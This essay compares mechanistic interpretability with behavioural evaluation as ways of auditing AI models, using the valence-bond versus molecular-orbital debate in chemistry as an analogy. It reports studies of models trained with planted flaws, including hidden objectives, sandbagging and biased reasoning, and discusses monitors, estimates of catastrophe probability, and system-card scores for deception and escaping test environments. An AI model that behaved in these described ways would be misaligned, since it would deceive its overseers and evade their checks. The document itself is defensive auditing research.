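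So a white-box tool may score badly in AuditBench because its output contains nothing useful or because Haiku 4.5 could not use it. A stronger agent might do better. The black-box results also need some caution. Text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, where it reached 86.6%, and its gains largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations. Part of its success may come from the resemblance between continuing a text and learning from documents. The budgets were not really equal either. The agent could write 25,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), but this limit excluded tool output, so a scaffolded tool could send the target far more prompts than the agent could write.

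### Pando and the elicitation confounder

Suppose a researcher gives one auditor an interpretability tool and another only a chat window, and the first finds more flaws. The tool may have revealed something that no conversation could, or the second auditor may have missed flaws that better questions would have found. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, where eliciting a behaviour means getting a model to show it. The effect can be large. In AuditBench, the agent with the best prompting technique gained 23 points just from having a helper write the prompts.

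Textbooks make the same mistake when they judge VB theory by the O=O drawing. The analogy is imperfect, because Pauling had published the better VB treatment by 1931 and anyone could have compared MO theory with it, whereas nobody knows how well the best possible questioning of an AI model would work. A white-box tool that outperforms questioning today may lose its advantage when somebody thinks of a better question.

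Zhong and colleagues tried to control for this by deciding in advance how much the questioner could learn. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong facts, and a third had no training in explaining.

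An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to work out the rule. A second agent used that rule to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. Some of the agents also had the output of one extra tool. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two points.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No training in explaining | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
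|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no useful explanation or a false one, two related white-box methods, gradients and relevance patching, added three to five points. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea. The other tools gave no reliable improvement, including the logit lens, which translates the activations at each stage of the computation into the words they most favour.

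Zhong and colleagues looked into why the tools differed. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching scores, but about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Another 47% of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which fact it was. The logit lens could show that the model was processing the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

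Even this careful comparison may underrate black-box testing, for two reasons. First, the agents saw ten randomly chosen cases and could not pick their own. A real investigator could change one fact at a time and see how the answer changes, which roughly measures what a gradient measures. Second, relevance patching's advantage was about ten points when the agents saw only three decisions, and it shrank as they saw more.

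The other reason is a simple program that Zhong and colleagues ran for comparison. Without a language model or white-box tool, it generates many possible rules of the right form, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and predicts each new case by a vote among them. It scored 77.1% on the models with no training in explaining and 78.5% on the misleading ones, where relevance patching scored 78.7%. The program had an unfair advantage because it was given the form of the rules. But its scores show that the ten decisions contained more information than the agents extracted. A better black-box method could have found some of the information that relevance patching added.

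### How the test models affect the result

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found another problem with Pando. A model organism is a model that researchers give a flaw so that they can study it. Training to answer with a single yes or no had damaged many of Pando's models. Their scores for general conversation fell to about 86% of the original model's, and their reasoning no longer looked normal. One gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Questioning a model will look less useful than it is if the model has lost the ability to explain itself.

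Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, with the same hidden rules, and recovered most of the lost quality. The earlier damage may also have made white-box tools less effective, since the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, and they do not claim that the recovery caused the improvement.

They also trained 163 models with biases in medical reasoning. Some of these models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent could question each model and use part of its budget on white-box tools. All three tools helped find the racial bias, but one of them made the agent's results worse on the age bias. Questioning alone worked best on the models that mentioned the bias when reasoning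 aloud. So whether white-box tools help can depend on the bias, even when the same researchers use the same procedure.

*AuditBench* showed that results depend on whether a model learned its behaviour from documents or conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion about training methods from tests on a much smaller model with harmless quirks. A single family of test models can therefore favour a tool by accident.

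### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising model behaviours that nobody had planted and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

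They then tested how well AI agents could predict the results of such experiments. An agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had done well in audits of planted flaws, but here none improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for agents from three companies. Having an AI system search overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools did not help either.

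Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A planted flaw often shows up inside a model as a concept that is out of place. For instance, if a model is hiding a secret word, the word may be active when nothing in the conversation relates to it. The cause of ordinary behaviour, by contrast, is already in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

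This is the best evidence so far that successes with planted flaws may not carry over to ordinary models, but it covers only part of interpretability. The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. That rule is reasonable, but it excludes the interventions researchers normally use to test whether a feature causes a behaviour. The contest also used only questions that a behavioural experiment could answer. Interpretability may be most useful for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what a model did.

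Two studies from the autumn of 2026 examined the written explanations that natural language autoencoders produce. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It almost always did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text, so the tool had brought out knowledge that the model could not report. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better using only the text, so an auditor who can use a stronger model would gain little from the tool on these tasks. The tool might be more useful for auditing the most capable model in the world, because no stronger model would be available.

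Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave monitors the explanations and asked them to choose between a true account of the model and convincing false ones. The monitors could tell which conversation an explanation belonged to but could barely pick out the true account. A monitor that read the conversation could almost always pick it out. The comparison favours the monitor that read the conversation, because it tested facts that could be settled from the conversation, but these are also the easiest facts on which to check whether an explanation can be trusted.

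### A method that belongs to both sides

The ranking in AuditBench has already changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small addition to the weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter was not trained on the AuditBench models, but attaching it to them raised the agent's success rate to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best one.

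They also tried the adapter on the models from the UK sandbagging game. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that had other flaws. This is some signal where earlier methods had largely failed, but the adapter gave too many false reports to be relied on for judging a single model. On a copy of Anthropic's model with the hidden objective, the adapter produced admissions of 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the objective behind them.

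The adapter needs the model's weights, so it counts as white-box access. But the investigator then only asks the model questions and reads the answers, without looking at activations. If the adapter or something like it turns out to be the best auditing tool, neither camp could easily claim that its approach had won. The adapter works less well on behaviours that were already in the model before the adapter was trained. The share of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% in one test and from 26% to 10% in another. Developers checking a new model for flaws that arose in its main training would face this harder case.

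### What a decisive test would need

A contest could decide between the approaches only if both sides wrote down their predictions in advance. Karvonen and colleagues come closest, because their agents had to predict the result before seeing it. But no prediction in their contest followed from one approach and conflicted with the other. For a test as good as Hückel's rule, interpretability researchers would have to use a model's internals to predict its behaviour on a certain kind of input, and behavioural evaluators would have to predict something different based on all their previous tests.

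People who believe in a method should also be the ones to tune it, so that the experiment compares the best version of each. Black-box testers should be free to choose their own questions and to use the best helper models the investigators can get. White-box testers should be allowed to intervene on activations as well as read them. Wang and colleagues say that someone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly talk to it too. The fair comparison is therefore between the best questioning alone and the best questioning with white-box tools added.

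The two sides need equal budgets, or the side with more tools will also have more chances. Wang and colleagues counted each use of a white-box tool as two of their agent's turns, which at least left it fewer turns for questions. A full accounting would also include computing time and researchers' hours, and it would need a rule for counting the resources spent building a tool. Training a natural language autoencoder is expensive, but developers can reuse it, so whether it is worth the money may depend on how many audits they use it in.

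The hardest requirement to meet is that the organisers know the right answer. They know it if they planted the flaw, but planted flaws can leave unusual traces that make a white-box tool look better than it is. If the behaviour arose naturally, they usually know its cause only from a behavioural experiment that the behavioural evaluators could also have run, which makes those evaluators very unlikely to lose. Organisers might avoid these problems by letting a flaw develop from a fault in otherwise ordinary training, such as a scoring error that they know about and the teams do not. The flaw should appear only in situations too rare for either team to meet by chance. The organisers could then create those situations at the end and see which team had correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

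They would need to do this with several training methods and include some models with no planted flaw. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so a tool that caused many false alarms did little harm to its results. In the sandbagging game, which included honest models, false alarms were one of the main problems.

The organisers would also have to choose which question the contest should answer. Barez and colleagues point out that a behavioural test can show that a request gets past a model's safeguard without showing why the safeguard failed or which part of the model to repair. A contest that counts only detected flaws gives no credit for explaining the failure, so a developer who wants to repair a model could reasonably prefer white-box tools even if those tools lost.

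Finally, the organisers should keep some of the test models secret and repeat the contest. VB theory could not explain oxygen well in September 1929, but two years later it could. The side that loses the first round should likewise have the chance to try better tools on models it has never seen.

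## Whether the two AI approaches could also be shown to be equivalent

The equivalence of the two bonding theories concerns a single object, a molecule's wave function, and chemists use a single quantity, the energy, to judge which of two guesses at it is better. Each theory has a complete list of terms, and chemists can convert either list into the other. To prove a similar equivalence between mechanistic interpretability and behavioural evaluation, theorists would need counterparts to the wave function, the energy, and the two convertible lists.

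Interpretability researchers and testers can study the same network, and in principle each camp has a complete description of it. The researchers have the weights, and the testers have an enormous table giving the probability of every possible output for every possible input. It is less clear whether anyone can convert each description into the other, or whether the camps could agree on a quantity to measure.

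### Going from weights to behaviour and back

The weights determine the table. A language model writes one token at a time. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one, for example by always taking the most likely. Anyone with the weights and the rule can fill in any row of the table by running the model.

The table need not determine the mechanism. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both give the same answer for every *n*, such as 5,050 for *n* = 100, so no collection of outputs can show which program produced it. A third program looks up the answer in a stored list that stops at 1,000. It fails for larger numbers, so only a test above 1,000 can distinguish its outputs from those of the other two.

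The third program is the one that should worry a safety researcher. If two models gave the same outputs on every possible input, they would be equally safe to use as they stand. Their different mechanisms would matter only if somebody changed the models. A programmer can make the first program start adding at 5 by changing one number, but has to write a new formula for the second. Two models with identical behaviour could likewise react differently to the same further training.

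Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections only reorders the list of weights. In many networks, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *z* and outputs max(*z*, 0), which is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving those that lead out doesn't change the network's output, because max(2*z*, 0) = 2 max(*z*, 0).

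Apart from harmless changes like these, a network's outputs sometimes do determine its weights. The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that they do so in almost all networks whose neurons apply a particular S-shaped function instead. But his theorem assumes exact knowledge of the outputs and does not cover today's language models, which have other kinds of parts.

A network's weights can also reveal less than one might expect. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This would scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. A reader could not tell whether a scrambled summing program used the loop or the formula. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless.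 The center therefore wants to watch the training and record each new structure as it forms. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary training hides a network's workings so well.

Even tiny networks that nobody has tried to scramble are hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (mostly weights) that learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the center's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but failed. A full list of weights is therefore a complete description in the sense that a computer can run the network from it, but it doesn't by itself explain how the network works.

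### When several explanations fit the same network

Interpretability researchers want an explanation of a network that is much shorter than its weights, and they need a way to check whether it is correct. One strict standard is causal abstraction. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and match each of its intermediate steps to a part of the network. They then run the network on one input, but replace the activations in one of those parts with the values it had on a different input. If the algorithm is right, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output does when they make the same swap at the matching step.

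Several algorithms can meet the same standard for explaining a network. The task called XOR is to answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on. One algorithm checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are, and answers yes if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first switch is on and whether only the second is on, and answers yes if either check succeeds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and each fitted in more than one place. The paper calls an explanation identifiable if the chosen standard rules out every incompatible alternative, so the explanations of this network were not identifiable.

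Chemists also have different pictures of methane's electrons, but they can show by adding and subtracting orbitals that the pictures describe the same wave function. The XOR algorithms give different accounts of which steps the network carries out, and no similar conversion reconciles them. But the example may exaggerate the problem, because two switches have only four settings, which leaves few ways to catch a wrong algorithm. A larger task would offer many more.

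A different danger is finding an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

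Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. Until explanations regularly pass such tests, theorists who want to prove an equivalence will not know which account of a network's internals to use.

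### Why nobody can finish the tests

Testers cannot complete their table either. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible inputs of just 100 tokens, so they can only test a sample.

Suppose one input in a million triggers a serious failure. The chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100,000 tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers would need about 3 million tests. Yet if users sent this model 100 million requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

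More generally, if *n* random tests find no failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble what users will send and that the model behaves the same way when it detects a test.

Red-teamers don't choose their inputs at random, and a good guess can expose a failure long before the three-millionth try. But if skilled testers find nothing, they can't estimate a failure rate from that, because they don't know how likely they were to find a failure if one existed.

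Chemists who stop before completing their list of configurations or structures are better off than people who stop testing an AI model. Each addition to the list can only lower the calculated energy or leave it unchanged, so chemists can watch the result level off and compare it with experiment. Testers can't tell from a model's first hundred thousand good answers whether a bad one is still to come.

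### What internal evidence can add to a prediction

Zhong and colleagues, who built Pando, also proved a limit on how much white-box tools can help. Their Proposition 1 concerns somebody who wants to predict a model's yes-or-no output *Y* on a new input *X*. The predictor has a transcript *D* of earlier inputs and outputs and the model's own explanation *V*, and may also have the output *W* of a white-box tool. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor. The proposition is:

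0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I* is conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reduces the uncertainty about *Y* for somebody who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. Internal evidence can raise the best possible accuracy only if it contains information about *Y* that the transcript and the explanation don't.

A little information may still be useful. The uncertainty of a fair coin toss is about 0.69 in the natural units of this formula. If the tool supplies 0.005, less than a hundredth of that, the formula's limit on the gain in accuracy is √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. For large amounts of information, the limit is higher than any gain the tool could achieve. Removing all the uncertainty about a coin toss could raise accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points, but the formula's limit is 59.

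This does give a kind of equivalence. Somebody with a complete table of the model's behaviour would gain nothing from the weights when predicting its next output, and somebody with all the weights could run the model and wouldn't need the table. If the model chooses its outputs partly at random, both people know the same probabilities. Each complete description therefore predicts behaviour perfectly, though the table may still leave the mechanism unknown.

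Unlike the chemical theorem, this equivalence provides no way to convert a partial description of one kind into the other. Chemists can multiply out a single filling of the orbitals to get the corresponding structures, but no one has a comparable method for converting ten features into the equivalent number of test results.

The proposition also assumes a perfect reasoner, which no auditor is. For instance, the agents in Pando missed some of what they could have inferred from the ten decisions. A white-box tool can help an imperfect auditor notice something in the transcript, even if it adds no information in the proposition's sense.

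### A number that both camps could estimate

The Alignment Research Center's work comes closest to providing a shared quantity. A hypothetical detector scores each of a model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average score over all the inputs the model will receive is the probability of catastrophe. Behavioural evaluators can estimate this probability by running the model on a random sample of those inputs, and the center hopes to calculate it from the weights. Since both methods would give a value for the same quantity, anyone could compare their errors, much as chemists compared calculated binding energies for hydrogen.

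The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which knowing a network's structure would greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions are all met, and each is met by one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this directly, but someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could measure each one separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

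The center's main conjecture is the matching sampling principle. The average of *N* random samples has an expected squared error of Var/*N*, where Var is the variance of a single output. According to the conjecture, every type of network has a mechanistic estimation method that does at least as well in roughly the time *N* runs would take. The method may use a short explanation of the particular network. Its estimates must be good for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

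The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its examples make the meaning fairly clear. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a program with *n*-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the program returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other evidence would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it is not allowed to assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Behavioural evaluators make that assumption whenever they generalise from their tests.

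Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that a mechanistic method can beat sampling in one case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network of successive layers of neurons. Wu and colleagues gave theirs random weights and estimated its average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. They worked one layer at a time through to the output, calculating the average activation of each neuron, how the activations vary together, and further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve.

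For networks with *n* neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reduce the typical error to about ε. The best mechanistic method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², provided ε is small enough, so it is faster by a factor of about *n*. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues measured the errors against averages that also came from sampling, using 17 billion samples.

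The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many random samples would almost always contain no examples of an event that rare. If the method worked on real language models, it could help with failures that random tests miss. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that good estimates of this kind could catch deceptive alignment during training, even when a model behaves well on every training input.

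That is still a distant goal. The method depends on the weights being random, and training gives them structure that the current calculation would miss. The method also uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but the existing code often takes longer to run. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited the public to improve on the method for random networks with eight hidden layers, and offered at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

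Theorists have also found a limit to how much better than sampling such methods can be. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that a mechanistic method could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. This is true for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfy a random logical formula, but in December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic methods do as well as sampling, but the principle remains unproved.

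Like the chemical theorem, a proof of the principle would connect two ways of calculating the same number. But it would show only that methods based on the weights can match sampling, not that testers can recover the mechanism. It might not satisfy most interpretability researchers either. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the center's work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Yet the center expects its explanations to be as long as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. A researcher who wants to understand why a model deceives its users would then get a reliable number but no explanation they could understand.

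### Neurons and features

The choice between describing a network by its individual neurons or by sparse features is closer to the chemical case. Both descriptions start from the same activations, and each feature is a weighted combination of neurons, just as a molecular orbital is a weighted sum of atomic ones. If researchers used as many features as neurons, and no feature was a weighted combination of the others, they could convert exactly between the two descriptions.

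In practice the conversion is not exact. A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. A researcher can calculate the features from the neurons' activations, but can only approximately reconstruct the activations from the features.

The network also treats individual neurons differently from combinations of them, because it applies max(*z*, 0) to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have total inputs of 3 and −1. Applying max(*z*, 0) to each gives 3 and 0. The same inputs can be described by their sum, 2, and their difference, 4, but max(*z*, 0) leaves both of these unchanged, so converting back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. Chemists can rotate a molecule's filled orbitals without changing anything measurable, but a researcher who rotates the neurons has to change the rule for the next step of the computation. This is a reason to start with neurons,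 although a combination of them may still be easier to understand.

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90% of the halves in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

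*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. It finds that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The number of functions a neuron has therefore depends partly on whether researchers count by its inputs or its outputs, just as the ionic share of a bond depends on the chemist's choice of orbitals.

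The number of neurons a model needs is easier to agree on. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts in use, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. The 92.2% excludes a shared expert that is always on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that including it means the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%.

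The same post reports tests on 23 models, each allowed at most a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a clear function, nobody could read through that many to explain one token.

This kind of count could serve as the shared quantity for neurons and features. Researchers would set a limit on the error and count the units each description needs to stay within it, much as chemists count the structures or configurations a calculation needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so features may have no advantage on this measure.

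The better choice would still depend on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. These generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as the trained methods.

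## Differences between the chemical case and AI safety

AI safety differs from the chemical case in at least four ways. VB and MO theory describe the same molecules, while interpretability and behavioural evaluation are mostly ways of gathering evidence. Chemists also agreed on how to measure energies, studied molecules that do not change their behaviour when tested, and had decades to correct their mistakes. These differences weaken different parts of the usual comparison, and someone defending the precedent can respond to each.

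### Theories and methods

The simplest version of VB theory implied that oxygen is not magnetic, which is false. Nobody can refute interpretability in that way, because "look inside the network" is advice, as is "test its behaviour", and advice cannot be true or false. If a researcher studies a model's features and wrongly concludes that the model will cheat on a certain task, the researcher had a false hypothesis about that model, and perhaps an unreliable tool.

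The historian Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the set of concepts, methods and model solutions that a research community shares, which is broader than a theory. In Kuhn's account, a new field starts without a paradigm. Once researchers agree on one, they spend most of their time using it to solve puzzles. The puzzles they can't solve pile up until people question the basic assumptions, and this crisis ends when most of them have moved to a new paradigm. If interpretability and behavioural evaluation were rival paradigms, they might still compete much as the bonding theories did.

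In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argues that interpretability already has a paradigm, although researchers in the field often say it doesn't. He thinks it inherited one from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Researchers in all these fields assume that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread across many neurons. They also use similar methods. Neuroscientists switch off part of a brain by cooling it, and interpretability researchers delete part of a network. Both groups count finding a neuron that responds to one celebrity as a result, such as Jennifer Aniston in the brain or Donald Trump in an artificial network.

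Sharkey describes smaller paradigms within this one, which he calls waves. From about 2012, researchers in the first wave set out to show that networks contain structure people can understand, but they had trouble explaining neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. In the second wave, from 2022, researchers explained those neurons by superposition and used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. By June 2025, Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis too. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small autoencoders missed features, while larger ones split a feature into several narrower ones. Attempts to use features for practical tasks had given mixed results. He hoped that parameter decomposition would help. This method divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components that add up to the original weights.

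Adam Shai replied that this sounded much like the second wave. To illustrate, he rewrote part of Sharkey's argument to support an invented method called "activation decomposition". He also asked whether having a poor paradigm rather than none makes any practical difference to a field, and Sharkey was not sure it does. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what else to call a field that has no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Others pointed out that scientists in almost every field switch things off to see what happens, so the shared method is weak evidence that interpretability belongs to neuroscience.

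The opposite view depends on a higher standard, that a paradigm must explain the existing data well, apply widely and lead to further research. None of the field's leading ideas clearly meets it. Researchers have a rigorous mathematical account of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it is too detailed for most of their questions, such as whether a model has goals. The idea that models store concepts as directions in their activations is hard to test, because a researcher who can't find the direction for some concept can always blame the data or the choice of model. Superposition would explain why neurons have several meanings, but so would other hypotheses.

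Much of this disagreement is about the word "paradigm". Sharkey concedes that the field may well lack one if it is seen as part of machine learning. It matters more for the comparison with chemistry that the two sides are arguing about how to divide up a network, and that neither presents behavioural evaluation as the rival paradigm.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes interpretability as a research strategy that must complement testing. One of its examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, because some of its neurons respond to both images and text. Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this error. A doctor combines a patient's limp with an X-ray in much the same way, and has no reason to ask which of them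 is correct.

This difference most weakens the claim that the winner replaced the loser. A chemist who is satisfied with one account of a bond can do without the other, but someone who has learned why CLIP confuses apples with phones still needs to know how often it does so. The difference also weakens the claim of equivalence, because two theories are equivalent if they have all the same consequences, whereas two methods can only agree or disagree about particular models.

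In defence of the precedent, chemists also treated their theories as methods. Hoffmann eventually called them a tool kit, and many chemists used whichever let them calculate. Each approach to AI also rests on an assumption that could be wrong. Interpretability researchers assume that networks contain structure people can understand, and behavioural evaluators assume that a model's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But both assumptions could be right or both wrong, so evidence against one approach does little to support the other. The closest parallel to VB and MO theory is still the choice between neurons and features, which lies within interpretability.

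### Idealised agents and real models

Another pair of approaches in AI safety resembles the chemical case even less. Some theorists study idealised agents that always follow a given decision rule, while other researchers run experiments on current models. One such rule is causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Suppose two copies of a model must each decide, without communicating, whether to help the other at a small loss to itself. Under causal decision theory, neither should help, because neither copy's decision can influence the other's. Some theorists argue that both should help, since identical copies will almost certainly decide alike.

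Anthropic measures how closely its models follow the causal rule. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, lists this measure among the factors that bear on how reliable its assessment is, presumably because copies that treat their decisions as linked could coordinate without communicating. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as earlier models.

The theorists study ideal agents, while the experimenters study real models such as Mythos 5.1. Experiments on Mythos 5.1 can neither refute a theorem about ideal agents nor show how an ideal agent should choose. The two kinds of work bear on each other only if a theorist also claims that training will make real models resemble ideal agents. Experimenters could refute that claim, so a decisive prediction is possible here. But the theory of ideal agents would still hold, and it makes no sense to look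 for a proof that the theory is equivalent to a set of measurements.

### No agreed quantity to measure

Chemists who disagreed about orbitals agreed on hydrogen's binding energy because they could measure it without assuming either theory. AI safety has no comparable measurement that is independent of the rival approaches. Kästner and Crook note that no definition of a safe AI system works in every domain, although people usually associate safety with avoiding physical and psychological harm to humans.

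Even a single company, Anthropic, uses several measures. For the system card of Mythos 5.1, two AI investigators ran about 4,100 investigations of the model, and the card reports dozens of average scores. The scores cover deceiving users, trying to break out of a test environment, helping with chemical weapons, warmth and being fun. Some depend on contested moral judgements. For example, a model gets a worse score if it leaks information on its own initiative to expose wrongdoing, though someone who admires whistleblowers might call that model better aligned.

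The scores are also mixed. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and under pressure it was less honest than other recent Claude models. Whether it is better aligned than Opus 5 depends on how much weight each of these behaviours deserves.

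In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), safety means a low risk of catastrophic harm. The company argues that this risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. By this standard, a model with bad aims can still be safe if people can contain it. Measured behaviour can therefore improve while the estimated risk rises. Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 in the audit, but Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

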